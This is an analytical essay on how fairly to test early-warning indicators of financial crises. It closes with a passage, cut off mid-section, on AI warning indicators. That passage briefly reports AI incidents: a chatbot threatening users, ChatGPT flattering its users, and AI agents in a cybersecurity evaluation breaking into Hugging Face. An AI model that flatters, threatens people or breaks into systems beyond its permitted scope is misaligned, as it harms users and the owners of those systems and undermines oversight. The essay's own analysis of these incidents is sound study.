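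It remains unsettled whether flexible methods predict crises better than a logit. Beutel and colleagues left out neural networks, which were among Holopainen and Sarlin's best performers, because they took too long to compute, although early trials showed no large gain. When they replaced the gaps (deviations from trend) with simple growth rates, the nearest-neighbours method beat the logit on the credit and asset-price indicators. Most of the pre-crisis quarters in their test came before a single worldwide crisis. They also chose their indicators and crisis dates long after 2008, so even the logit's score is for a model that nobody was using in 2006. Their result is still a good reason to distrust high in-sample scores from flexible methods when there are only about twenty crises to learn from.

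### The bank failures of March 2023

In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, two US regional banks, failed after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. A week later, the Swiss authorities announced a state-supported takeover of Credit Suisse by UBS. IMF staff (2023) described Credit Suisse's collapse as the first failure of a globally important bank since the 2008 crisis.

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Review* (2023) points to two weaknesses in the American banks. Their deposits were concentrated and mostly uninsured, and they had large unrealised losses on bonds. Rising interest rates cause such losses because older bonds pay less than new ones. If a bank owns ten-year bonds paying 1.5 percent and market rates rise to 4 percent, the bonds lose about 20 percent of their value. A bank with half its assets in such bonds would lose a tenth of its assets,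 which could equal all of its capital. The loss may not appear in its accounts until a run by uninsured depositors forces it to sell the bonds.

The standard country-level indicators were not designed to detect weaknesses like those of Silicon Valley Bank. Beutel and colleagues used ten variables, none of which measured uninsured deposits or bond losses, and left out bank balance sheets because the records were too short. Their only interest-rate variable had an estimated effect close to zero. A low crisis probability from such a model in 2022 would therefore not have been evidence that Silicon Valley Bank was safe. Angeloni, Claessens and colleagues (2025), in *Much Money, Little Capital, and Few Reforms*, trace the weaknesses partly to years of low interest rates and central-bank bond buying, and partly to unfinished banking reforms.

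It is also unclear whether an indicator that gave no signal before March 2023 missed a crisis. Bank shares fell that month by about 25 percent in the United States and 14 percent in Europe. Baron, Verner and Xiong's rules count a crisis if bank shares fall more than 30 percent from their previous peak and bank failures are widespread, or if there is a severe withdrawal of short-term funding. These one-month falls don't show how far shares were below their peak, and whether the runs on a few banks were severe enough to count is a matter of judgment.

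The IMF has since changed its global stress test, which estimates how banks would cope with a bad shock, to reflect the lessons of March 2023. It has also added risk indicators that use market prices and analysts' forecasts. These may well identify the next bank with the same weaknesses, but like short-term foreign debt as an indicator after the Asian crises, they can only be tested on a later episode.

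## Why an indicator stops working: overfitting, changed conditions or policy response

A warning indicator that did well on past crises and badly since may never have had any predictive power, because it was fitted to chance features of those crises. It may have had real predictive power and lost it when the economy changed. Or officials may have acted on its warnings and prevented the crises that would have proved them right. An analyst should drop an indicator that never had predictive power, re-estimate one that is out of date, and keep using one that has been helping officials prevent crises.

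The three explanations predict different patterns of failure.

| Explanation | When performance falls | Where it falls | What else should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | As soon as the data used to build the indicator end | Everywhere, including in older data that the builder did not use | No link to how widely people know the indicator |
| Changed conditions | When the economy changes, whether or not anyone has published the indicator | Wherever the change happened | Similar indicators get worse at the same time |
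| Policy response | After officials start to use the indicator | Where officials are able and willing to act | Visible action after warnings, and fewer crises |

One failed forecast rarely shows which explanation is right, though its date can sometimes rule one out. Kaminsky and her colleagues had only just set out their thresholds when Thailand devalued in July 1997, so officials can hardly have been responding to the model's alarms for 1995 and 1996. An indicator's later recovery can also help identify why it failed. The yield spread did not signal the 1990 recession but did signal slower growth in 2001, which is better explained by a change in the causes of recessions than by pure overfitting.

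### How a published indicator can defeat itself

Berg and Pattillo remark that officials often fight "the previous battle", so they tend to respond to the most obvious signs of the last crisis. A warning system that works at first might therefore stop working once its designers publish it. Berg and Pattillo call this a version of the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued in the 1970s that patterns in past data depend on how people expected the government to behave, so the patterns can change when policy does. Suppose low reserves used to come before attacks on a currency because investors expected the central bank to run out of dollars. If the government then promises to borrow dollars whenever reserves run low, investors have less reason to attack, and the same low level of reserves becomes less dangerous.

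A related idea is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when officials try to use it for control. One reason is that they can improve the number without improving what it stands for. Suppose a country owes $20 billion within a year and has $10 billion in reserves, so its ratio of short-term debt to reserves is 2. If the central bank borrows another $10 billion for six months and adds it to reserves, the country owes $30 billion and holds $20 billion. The ratio falls to 1.5, but the country is still $10 billion short.

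Bussière (2013), in *In Defense of Early Warning Signals*, states these worries as an "impossibility theorem", which holds that a model cannot both predict crises correctly and help officials avoid them. If a model is reliable, officials will act on its forecasts. If they succeed, the crises will not happen and the forecasts will be wrong.

Bussière thinks the policy-response argument is weaker than it seems, because it depends on officials believing the models and acting on them. Few currency crises followed those of Argentina and Turkey in the early 2000s, and many institutions moved their researchers to other work. Preventive measures also use up money and political support immediately, while nobody sees the crisis they prevent. Governments without a clear majority may delay or drop reforms, and elections also tend to delay them. An earlier study by Bussière and Christian Mulder found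 that elections and unstable governments had a significant effect in a crisis model.

Bussière tested an old model on the currency falls of late 2008. He and Mulder had published it in 1999, and the IMF had drawn on it for its advice on reserves, so officials had had years to change policy in response. The model uses the change in the real exchange rate over four years, short-term debt relative to reserves, and the current account deficit. Bussière kept the old coefficients and found that countries with bad readings generally came under the most pressure. Brazil ranked third in both predicted and actual pressure. Hungary was predicted to rank second but ranked eighth, and Malaysia did much worse than predicted. This is good evidence that publication had not made the indicators useless, although Bussière chose which of several 1999 versions to test after he knew what had happened in 2008.

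### Warnings that bring on the crisis

A warning can also cause the crisis it describes. On June 26, 2008, Senator Charles Schumer wrote to bank regulators, concerned about whether IndyMac, a California bank, could survive. The letter became public, and depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days. The bank's regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (2008), closed it and named the run that followed the letter as the immediate cause. According to KPBS (2008), the run reinforced itself because IndyMac reported its heavy withdrawals to the securities regulator, its share price dropped, and more depositors became frightened.

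Schumer rejected the blame, replying that the letter revealed nothing new, that the bank's problems had been building for years, and that the regulator had been "asleep at the switch" (Sun Journal, 2008). He and the regulator could both be right, since a weak bank can last for months without a run.

A test of an indicator would count a self-fulfilling warning as a correct signal. Such warnings therefore make the indicator's record look better, whereas policy action that prevents a crisis makes it look worse. Bussière expects that if such warnings were common, forecasts would become much more accurate, and crises might start at different indicator readings than before. Keeping warnings secret reduces the danger of a run but makes the forecaster's record harder for outsiders to check.

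### Averted crises in the record

The four-cell table has no cell for a crisis that officials prevented, so the warning that prompted them to act counts as a false alarm.

Suppose that 80 of 1,000 cases would end in a crisis if nobody acted. An indicator gives 100 signals, 40 of them before those crises. Officials act on 60 of the signals, chosen without knowing which are right, and their action prevents two-thirds of the crises it is aimed at. They therefore respond to 24 of the 40 crises that the indicator detected, and prevent 16 of them.

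| | Nobody acts | Officials act on 60 warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct signals | 40 | 24 |
| False alarms | 60 | 76 |
| Missed crises | 40 | 40 |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The indicator is equally good in both columns. If officials acted on every warning and always prevented the crisis, all 100 signals would count as false alarms, and every crisis that still happened would be one the indicator had missed.

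The best way to tell averted crises from real false alarms is to keep a dated record of what officials did after each warning. In the example, a crisis follows 16 of the 40 ignored warnings (40 percent) but only 8 of the 60 that officials acted on (13 percent). If the indicator were useless, a crisis would follow about 8 percent of the ignored warnings, which is the base rate.

This comparison works only if the ignored warnings were about as serious as the others. Officials usually act on the warnings that worry them most, which leaves the milder ones in the ignored group and makes the indicator look worse than it is. Researchers could look for warnings that officials ignored for reasons unrelated to their seriousness, such as an approaching election, but elections may themselves affect the risk of a crisis.

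Officials may also act before any signal appears. A government that builds up reserves because it has read the research may never cross the warning threshold. Bussière cites the large build-up of reserves in the 2000s as suggestive evidence that governments had learned from the models. If so, the result would be fewer signals and fewer crises rather than more false alarms.

### Measuring the causes in stock returns

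There are too few financial crises to measure the three causes separately. The best attempt to do so comes from the stock market, where researchers have published many predictors of which shares will do better than others. Most of these predictors have decades of monthly data and a known publication date. Investors who read the research can trade on a pattern until it shrinks, much as officials can act on a warning.

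McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 studies, such as a company's size or its recent share-price gains. For most of them, they calculated the monthly return from buying the 20% of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the 20% with the lowest. They then compared these returns across three periods.

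| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Drop from original sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study's sample | 323 months | 0.582% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

The drops come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier returns, so they differ a little from what the averages imply.

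Returns that came from luck and searching should disappear as soon as the sample ends, before most investors have heard of the predictor. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26 percent drop before publication as the upper limit on statistical bias. Some investors probably saw early drafts and traded on them, which would make the true bias smaller. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the publications. After publication, investors traded the shares involved more and bet more against those that the predictors marked as overpriced. The drop after publication was still 53 percent when McLean and Pontiff removed each month's average return across all the predictors, which should take out any general decline over time.

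The split between bias and publication is not very precise. An earlier draft, McLean and Pontiff (2013), covered 82 predictors and put the bias at about 10 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the total drop after publication at about 35 percent. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, point out that the gap between sample and publication is so short that the 26 percent estimate could be anything from 0 to 46 percent.

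The preferred method estimates the bias from how strong the published results are, using the formula for regression to the mean. The estimated spread of true effects is about three times the typical sampling error, so luck accounts for 1 ÷ (1 + 3²), or 10 percent, of the published result. More elaborate versions in three separate studies give 10 to 15 percent. The timing also suggests a small bias, because average returns fell by about 25 percent in three years, 40 percent in five and 50 percent in ten. The effect of luck should have disappeared within months, so most of the decline must be a real change in what the predictors earn.

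Whether a real change comes from publication or from changed conditions is the main point in dispute. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, searched 29,000 accounting ratios without theory and kept those that had worked in the same years as each published predictor. Afterwards, the searched ratios kept 51 percent of their returns and the published predictors 53 percent. If publication were the main cause, the published predictors should have lost more. The comparison is not decisive, because the search rediscovered many published themes, such as heavy investment and share issues, and investors trading on the published versions would have reduced the returns on both.

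Chen and colleagues also allowed for a general fall in returns after 2004, when information technology had made trading easier. They then found no separate drop after the sample ended for predictors that their discoverers had not explained as a reward for risk. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) likewise finds that returns after 2005 were much smaller whether or not a predictor had been published by then. These results favour changed conditions as the explanation, but they conflict with McLean and Pontiff's finding that the drop remained after they controlled for time.

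Evidence from other countries supports publication as the explanation for the fall in returns. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, studied 241 predictors in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. If better technology were the cause, returns should have fallen in other countries too, because technology also improved there. Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to trading keep investors from exploiting the patterns elsewhere.

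Other researchers still put more weight on overfitting. Linnainmaa and Roberts (2017), in *The History of the Cross Section of Stock Returns*, found that most predictors based on company accounts were also weaker in data from before the original samples. Investors in those years could not have read the research, so publication cannot explain the weakness. Chen and Zimmermann reply that markets were different then, which would make this another case of changed conditions. Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, tried to predict which of 72 strategies would decay most. The year of publication accounted for 30 percent of the variation, and signs of overfitting, such as a complicated formula or dependence on a few shares, for another 15 percent. Measures of how easily investors could trade on a strategy added almost nothing. But the effect of publication year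 could reflect either overfitting or investors' reactions, since later researchers may have searched harder and later investors may have reacted faster.

Luck probably accounts for between a tenth and a quarter of the original returns, and the rest of the decline could be due to publication, changed conditions or both. This small share does not carry over to crisis indicators, because the return predictors were based on an average of 27 years of monthly returns. The invented indicator that gave a signal before eight of ten crises owed about 70 percent of its lead over the average candidate to luck.

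### When a failed forecast does not count against an indicator

The defence of an indicator whose warning came to nothing has four premises:

1. The warning meant that a crisis was likely if nobody acted.
2. Somebody acted.
3. The action was large enough and early enough to prevent a crisis.
4. Without the action, a crisis would probably have come.

If all four are true, the absence of a crisis is not evidence against the indicator. Bussière recommends stating warnings in this conditional form. This is reasonable as long as the forecaster does it beforehand. Official records can show whether somebody acted, and researchers can estimate whether the action was sufficient, for example whether a loan was big enough to cover the debts falling due.

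The premise that a crisis would have come without the policy response is the hardest to support, because nobody can observe what would have happened. The indicator's reading is not evidence for it, since the indicator's reliability is in dispute. Better evidence would come from similar countries that ignored similar warnings and had crises.

One false alarm is weak evidence against an indicator, even if no policy response explains it. If a crisis follows 40 percent of the indicator's signals when nobody acts, 60 percent of ignored warnings will be false alarms. Ten ignored warnings in a row without a crisis would be much stronger evidence against it, since the chance of that is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent, if the warnings are independent.

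A policy response cannot explain a missed crisis, because officials had no warning to respond to. Bussière argues that a miss is informative because it shows that something outside the model was at work. For example, models based on government budgets failed to predict the Asian crises, which helped economists rule out budget deficits as the cause. This is a good way to learn about crises, but no result could count against an indicator whose defenders explain every false alarm as an averted crisis and every miss as a new kind of crisis.

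In late 2008, some countries with large reserves still came under pressure, and a few had to borrow dollars from the US central bank. Bussière reads this as indirect evidence that officials had responded to the models, which left only crises that the models could not explain. But these countries would also have come under pressure if large reserves had never offered much protection. The claim that officials prevented a predicted crisis is testable only if the forecaster says, when issuing the warning, which actions would be enough to cancel it. If officials take none of them and no crisis comes, the warning was a false alarm.

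## How to test an indicator fairly

In a fair test, every forecast uses only information that was available on the forecast date, and the tester counts failures as carefully as successes. Each step in the table deals with one of the biases described so far.

| Step | Bias it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the indicators, thresholds, crisis window and crisis definition on a design date | Later searching, and changes to the definition of a crisis that suit the result | What the designer already knew about past crises |
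| Train only on months whose crisis window has closed | Labels that depend on crises still to come | Fewer and older data to learn from |
| Use the data vintage of the day | Later revisions | Hindsight in the choice of variables |
| Move forward one period at a time | Averages, weights and thresholds calculated from later data | Settings that the researcher tuned on the whole record |
| Hold out whole crisis waves | Leakage between neighbouring months and between countries hit together | Very few independent tests |
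| Compare with a naive baseline | Credit for what any simple rule would have forecast | Flattering results if the baseline is weak |
| Report false alarms and precision beside detections | Selection on the outcome | Averted crises that count as false alarms |
| Count every specification tried | Luck, once the researcher corrects for the number of trials | Searches that other people made on the same history |

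### Fixing the rule in writing

Suppose an economist wants to test credit growth as an indicator of banking crises. On the design date she writes down the data series, the threshold, the crisis window and the rule for what counts as a crisis, and gives someone else a dated copy. If two banks later need quiet rescues, she applies the written rule to decide whether that was a crisis.

The crisis definition can also introduce look-ahead bias, which is easy to forget. In their 2017 study, Boonman and colleagues calculated the average and standard deviation of their pressure index from 1990 to 2009 only, and used them to date the crises of 2010 to 2014. A collapse in 2014 therefore could not change the crisis threshold for earlier years.

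Beutel and colleagues limited their search by choosing ten indicators on economic grounds before comparing any methods. But they already knew about the 2008 crisis, and writing a plan in advance doesn't remove that knowledge. The only complete test uses crises that happen after the design date, as has been possible for the IMF's models since 1999.

### Walk-forward testing

In walk-forward testing, a researcher goes back to an early date, trains the model on what people knew then, records a forecast for the next period, then moves forward one period and repeats the process. This produces forecasts that somebody could have made at the time.

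*Calibration Bets on the Past* (2026), a study of neural networks that forecast financial returns, gives a clear example. To test the year 2020, the researchers train on 2012 to 2018, use 2019 to decide when to stop training, and only then look at 2020. They repeat this for each year from 2018 to 2025. They chose the networks' other settings once, on data up to 2016. Each forecast covers five days and belongs to the year in which the last day falls, so a forecast made at the end of December 2019 that runs into January belongs to 2020.

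Another way to keep test-period outcomes out of the training data is to leave a gap between the training and test periods. *ORCA* (2026), which describes a system for detecting changes in how asset prices move together, uses a gap of ten trading days because the system forecasts ten days ahead. A model that forecasts crises three years ahead needs a three-year gap.

Leaving out this gap can make a large difference to a model's score. Holopainen and Sarlin tested their models quarter by quarter from 2005, but in their main version they labelled the quarters before the 2008 crises as pre-crisis before anyone could have known it. They scored each model by its usefulness, the share of a perfect model's benefit that it delivers. When they dropped the quarters whose outcomes were not yet known, average usefulness fell from 46 to 32 percent. They also had to drop one indicator, which may account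 for part of the fall.

Dropping recent quarters would make an indicator look bad if it had worked only before 2008. Some object to this, but it is the right result in a test of forecasting, because an official in 2006 could not have known that the indicator would work.

Walk-forward testing also doesn't help if the researcher tuned the model beforehand on the whole record. Holopainen and Sarlin used cross-validation on data that included 2008 to choose settings such as the number of similar quarters to compare. Beutel and colleagues chose theirs using only data before the third quarter of 2005. This difference may partly explain why flexible methods did well in the first study and badly in the second.

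### Holding out whole waves

A researcher who holds out the Asian crises should remove every country's data from the training data, from the start of the crisis window in 1995 until the recovery ends, including countries that had no crisis. Otherwise the model can be fitted to Indonesian data that helps it predict Thailand's crisis.

With four waves of crises, such as 1982, 1994–95, 1997–98 and 2008, there are two ways to test an indicator on crises that weren't used to build it. Leaving out one wave at a time gives four tests, but in three of them the model trains on crises that came after the one being tested. Walking forward trains the model only on earlier waves, but it gives at most three tests, and the first uses a model trained on a single wave.

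Researchers should also report results separately for each wave of crises, because an average can hide a failure in one of them. *Systemic Risk Radar* (2025) tests models of stock market crashes on three crises and finds that no model is best in all three.

### Precision, the area under the curve and a baseline

Precision is the share of alarms that a crisis follows, or A/(A+B) in the four-cell table. A detection rate means little without it.

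Both numbers depend on the threshold. To compare indicators without choosing a threshold, researchers try every one and plot the share of pre-crisis periods with a signal against the share of calm periods with a signal. The area under this curve is the AUC, which Kapoor and Narayanan used for models of civil war. Suppose three pre-crisis quarters score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four calm quarters score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The pre-crisis quarter scores higher in nine of the 12 possible pairs of a pre-crisis and a calm quarter, so the AUC is 0.75. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so an indicator can have a high AUC but low precision when crises are rare. The AUC also reflects thresholds that no official would use.

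In *Systemic Risk Radar*, a random forest gave warnings in 95 percent of the danger periods around the dot-com crash. Its AUC was only 0.29, so it usually gave higher risk scores to calm periods than to dangerous ones. The detection rate alone would have made the model look excellent.

The simplest baseline is to forecast the base rate every time. A better one is a free public series, because an official needs to know whether the new indicator adds anything to it. *ORCA* uses five baselines. One, a well-known turbulence index, had an AUC of 0.605 against 0.741 for the new system, because turbulence peaks during crises and not before them. Beating such a baseline shows less than beating one that does give early warning. The difference may also be due to chance, and *How to evaluate an early warning system* (Candelon, Dumitrescu and Hurlin, 2012) provides statistical tests for whether one model's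 forecasts are better than another's.

### The cost of each kind of error

Choosing a threshold requires deciding how much worse a missed crisis is than a false alarm. Boonman and colleagues (2017), for example, used the current account balance to predict currency crises in eight emerging economies from 1990 to 2009, a sample with 17 crises and 119 calm country-years. Their strict threshold gives a signal when the balance is at least 1.4 standard deviations below average, the middle one when it is at least 0.3 below, and the lax one when it is less than 0.8 above. The table also includes two rules that need no indicator. Each false alarm has a weight of 1, and each missed crisis has a weight of 3, 8 or 20.

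| Rule | Missed crises | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 3 | If a miss costs 8 | If a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 17 | 0 | 51 | 136 | 340 |
| Strict threshold | 13 | 5 | 44 | 109 | 265 |
| Middle threshold | 5 | 50 | 65 | 90 | 150 |
| Lax threshold | 1 | 89 | 92 | 97 | 109 |
| Always warn | 0 | 119 | 119 | 119 | 119 |

The strict threshold is best if a missed crisis is between 1.25 and 5.6 times as bad as a false alarm, the middle one is best up to 9.75 times, and the lax one up to 30. Below 1.25 an official would do better to ignore the indicator, and above 30 to be on guard all the time.

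Researchers often leave this cost implicit. A common method is to minimise

loss = θ × (share of crises missed) + (1 − θ) × (share of calm periods with a false alarm)

Setting θ to 0.5 gives equal weight to the two error rates, so with 17 crises and 119 calm years, one missed crisis adds as much to the loss as seven false alarms. Beutel and colleagues use the same weights on data with 171 pre-crisis and 1,608 calm quarters, so a missed pre-crisis quarter counts about 9.4 times as much as a false alarm. Holopainen and Sarlin give missed crises a weight of 0.8, but they apply it to the number of errors instead of the rates, so a miss counts only four times as much as a false alarm. They assume that a signal leads to an internal investigation, which is cheap, and that a false alarm does serious harm only if officials announce it.

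The tester has to set the threshold on the training data, and a threshold based on a small sample may not work on later data. For the change in import cover (reserves relative to imports), the threshold with the best noise-to-signal ratio caught six of 17 crises in the training data. In the later test period, using early data, it caught none of six crises and gave four false alarms.

### A cryptocurrency index

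Farzulla and Maksakov (2026), in *ASRI*, carried out several of these steps and published the unfavourable results along with the good ones. Their index measures stress in cryptocurrency markets on a scale of 0 to 100. It gives a weight of 30 percent to stablecoins (tokens meant to stay worth one dollar), 25 percent to the liquidity of automated lending and trading services, 25 percent to stress in ordinary finance, and 20 percent to a lack of transparency.

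The daily data run from January 2021 to January 2026 and include four crises. In May 2022 the stablecoin UST and its sister token Luna collapsed. The lender Celsius and the fund Three Arrows Capital failed in June, and the exchange FTX went bankrupt in November. In March 2023 the failure of Silicon Valley Bank caused a major stablecoin to briefly lose its dollar peg.

With a fixed threshold of 50, the index caught three of the four crises. It missed Terra/Luna, because it peaked at only 46 before that crisis. Farzulla and Maksakov then ran a walk-forward test. For each crisis, they set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the index's values up to 90 days before the crisis, and checked whether the index crossed it in the final 30 days. It crossed the threshold before all four, on average about 26 days ahead.

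| Crisis | Threshold | First crossing, days before | Share of all days with an alarm | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra/Luna | 37.2 | 30 | 59% | 11% |
| Celsius and Three Arrows | 38.4 | 30 | 47% | 13% |
| FTX | 46.8 | 28 | 13% | 35% |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 50.6 | 15 | 8% | 26% |

For the two earliest crises, the record is close to what a useless indicator could achieve. The 2021 data were calm, so the thresholds were low, and the index was above them about half the time. About 7 percent of all days fell in the 30 days before a crisis, so days picked at random would have had a precision of 7 percent, compared with 11 and 13 percent for the index. One day above the threshold counted as a detection, so an index with no information would have had about a 28 percent chance of catching both crises (0.59 × 0.47) even if its alarms came in unbroken spells of many months, and a higher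 chance with shorter spells. The 30-day leads are simply the length of the window, because the index was already above the threshold when the window opened.

Farzulla and Maksakov acknowledge that they set the weights with knowledge of the whole period from 2021 to 2024, including the four crises. They take the four detections as evidence against look-ahead bias. This is reasonable for the thresholds, which depended only on earlier data, but the test cannot show whether hindsight influenced the weights or the choice of the four components, because those stayed the same throughout.

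The strongest evidence against the index came from comparing it with a baseline. The VIX, a standard measure of expected swings in US share prices that is free to use, had an AUC of 0.875 on the same days, against 0.866 for the index. Farzulla and Maksakov also ran a statistical test for an unusual rise in the index on 889 ordinary dates, and it detected one on 62 percent of them. They concluded that the test's results for the four crises could not count as evidence.

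The years since 2023 are a cleaner test of false alarms. The index spent about six weeks above 50 in July and August 2024, during a worldwide sell-off, and did not reach 50 in 2025. It stood at 40.6 on the day in February 2025 that thieves stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and the theft did not set off a wider crisis. The 2025 record is the better evidence because the designers' knowledge extended into 2024. But without a new crisis, nobody can tell whether the index would catch one, and Farzulla and Maksakov do not present it as a validated early warning system.

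### How little four crises can show

Suppose an indicator passes every step in the table and catches three of four new crises. The true detection rate could still be almost anything. The lower end of the usual 95 percent range is the rate p at which an indicator would catch three or more of four only 2.5 percent of the time:

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.19

The upper end is the rate at which it would catch three or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time:

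1 − p⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.99

| Crises caught | 95 percent range for the true detection rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 19% to 99% |
| 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% |
| 30 of 40 | 59% to 87% |

An indicator that catches 90 percent of crises in the long run has a 29 percent chance of catching exactly three of four, and one that catches 30 percent has an 8 percent chance. Catching three of four is therefore less than four times as likely with the better indicator, which is too small a difference to convince anyone who started out doubtful.

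These ranges assume that the crises are independent, so they are too narrow if the crises came in a wave. Terra/Luna and Celsius were about five weeks apart. Farzulla and Maksakov put the AUC of their index between 0.842 and 0.888 when they treated each day as independent. When they resampled blocks of 25 days to allow for the similarity of neighbouring days, the range became 0.756 to 0.949, about four times as wide.

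The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate because there are many more calm periods, though these also come in long spells that resemble each other.

### Theory, simple models and averaging

Because new crises are rare, researchers also try to reduce the risk of overfitting before the test. One way is to choose indicators from economic theory, which cuts the number of candidates tested. With five random candidates instead of 200, the chance that at least one gets a good record by luck falls from 74 percent to about 3 percent.

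The evidence that theory picks better indicators is weaker. In the stock market, published predictors later held up barely better than the ratios that Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann found by searching without theory. Economists can also find a theory for an indicator once they know it worked.

Simple models have fewer coefficients that can be fitted to chance features of the data. Farzulla and Maksakov used a plain weighted sum mainly because four crises were too few to estimate how the components might amplify one another. Beutel and colleagues' comparison also favours simple models. Holopainen and Sarlin found the opposite, but their result is less convincing because they tuned their models on data that included 2008.

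Averaging the forecasts of several models has better support. Holopainen and Sarlin combined their methods by majority vote, by a simple average of the probabilities and by an average that gave more weight to methods with better in-sample records. The combined models did significantly better than individual methods, both in cross-validation and quarter by quarter. Averaging works because some of the models' errors cancel. If m models have errors of equal variance with a correlation of ρ between any two, then

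variance of the average's error = single model's variance × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

Averaging 12 models reduces the variance by 46 percent if their correlation is 0.5, but by only 9 percent if it is 0.9. Models that learned from the same few crises are likely to have a correlation closer to 0.9, especially when the next crisis is of a new kind. Averaging indicators may not help much either. The cryptocurrency index had an AUC only 0.015 higher than that of its best single component.

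## Warning indicators for AI drawn from a few past surprises

Kaminsky and her colleagues had 76 currency crises to learn from, and their indicators did only somewhat better than guesswork in 1997. People who want early warning of trouble from artificial intelligence (AI) have perhaps ten past events, of two quite different kinds. Some are jumps in capability, when a new system can do something earlier systems could not, and others are harmful incidents, when a system does damage its developer did not intend. An indicator for jumps may not work for incidents. Rising test scores may come before a jump, but an incident also depends on what the developer lets the system access and how closely people monitor it.

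### The cases people cite

There is no agreed list of AI surprises, so the selection below is a judgement about which ones come up most often.

| Year | Surprise | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A neural network wins an image-recognition contest by a wide margin | Capability |
| 2016 | The program AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players | Capability |
| 2016 | Microsoft's chatbot Tay posts racist messages within a day of its release | Incident |
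| 2020 | OpenAI's GPT-3 adds three-digit numbers, which its smaller versions rarely could | Capability |
| 2023 | GPT-4 scores 86 percent on MMLU, a test of expert knowledge, where GPT-3 had scored 43 | Capability |
| 2023 | Microsoft's Bing chatbot sends users threats and declarations of love | Incident |
| 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users | Incident |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 more than doubles the longest task length measured for any model less than three months earlier | Capability |
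| 2026 | AI agents break into Hugging Face | Incident |

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how the agents had reasoned and worked together.

### Why these cases are weak evidence

An indicator built from the measures that moved before each of these events would be weak for five reasons.

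The table has only five jumps and four incidents. In the earlier example, five crises and 200 useless candidates gave a 74 percent chance that at least one candidate looked good. The incidents also have little in common. Three of them concern what a chatbot wrote, which is poor evidence about when an agent will break into another company's computers. There are no past cases of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the event that many people most want warning of. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They point out that nobody can check forecasts of AGI against the outcome, because it has not arrived.

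People also picked these cases because they were surprising. Suppose 20 big advances happened in a decade, and forecasters who watched computing power saw 15 of them coming. Only the other five go on the list of surprises, so computing power has a record of zero out of five, although it gave warning of the other 15. Choosing cases this way leaves out the successes of the signals people were already watching, which makes signals that nobody watched look better by comparison. This is an inference from how people choose the cases, and the size of the effect for AI is unknown. But it is a reason not to drop computing power for missing the famous surprises, and Sarma and colleagues rate computing power among the most robust signals available.

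An analyst can choose from many candidate signals, including benchmark scores, training costs, investment, hiring, published papers and what executives say in interviews. MMLU alone covers 57 subjects, so it supplies 57 series before anyone has chosen a threshold. Correcting for this search would require knowing how many signals people have looked at and dropped, and there is no record of that.

Lists of surprises leave out the calm periods in which the same signals appeared. In the LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) describes having seen reasonably compelling arguments that 2025 would bring very fast progress. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and several had training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. On that view, models might by August have managed half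 of the programming tasks that take a person eight hours. GPT-5 came out that month, and METR estimated that it managed half of the tasks that take a person 2.3 hours. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but there was no very large jump. The table above leaves out this false alarm, which matters because an analyst would probably also notice larger training runs before a real jump.

Finally, few AI benchmarks stay useful long enough to cover two surprises, the minimum for an indicator to have any record. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models all score near the top. After GPT-4, many models scored in the high 80s on MMLU, a few points apart. Developers also train toward the tests they know outsiders will use, an example of Goodhart's law. In one study that Sarma and colleagues cite, GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing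 answer option on MMLU 57 percent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test in training.

RAND's report supports the points about saturation and unresolved forecasts. The point about calm periods is an inference from the crisis literature. So is the conclusion from all five points that a good fit to past AI surprises is almost no evidence that an indicator works. The indicator may still be a good one, but trusting it requires a different reason.

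### Adding large numbers

GPT-3's addition is the standard example of a jump in ability, and it shows how much a jump can depend on how answers are scored. The second-largest version OpenAI trained, with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), got two-digit sums right about half the time and longer ones less than a tenth of the time. The full model, with 175 billion, got nearly every two-digit sum right and about 80 percent of three-digit sums. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases and called them emergent abilities, meaning abilities that large models have, small models lack, and extending the small models' results would not have predicted.

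Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. The usual rule gives no credit unless every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets a k-digit answer right with probability pᵏ.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Five-digit answers fully right | Ten-digit answers fully right |
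|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |

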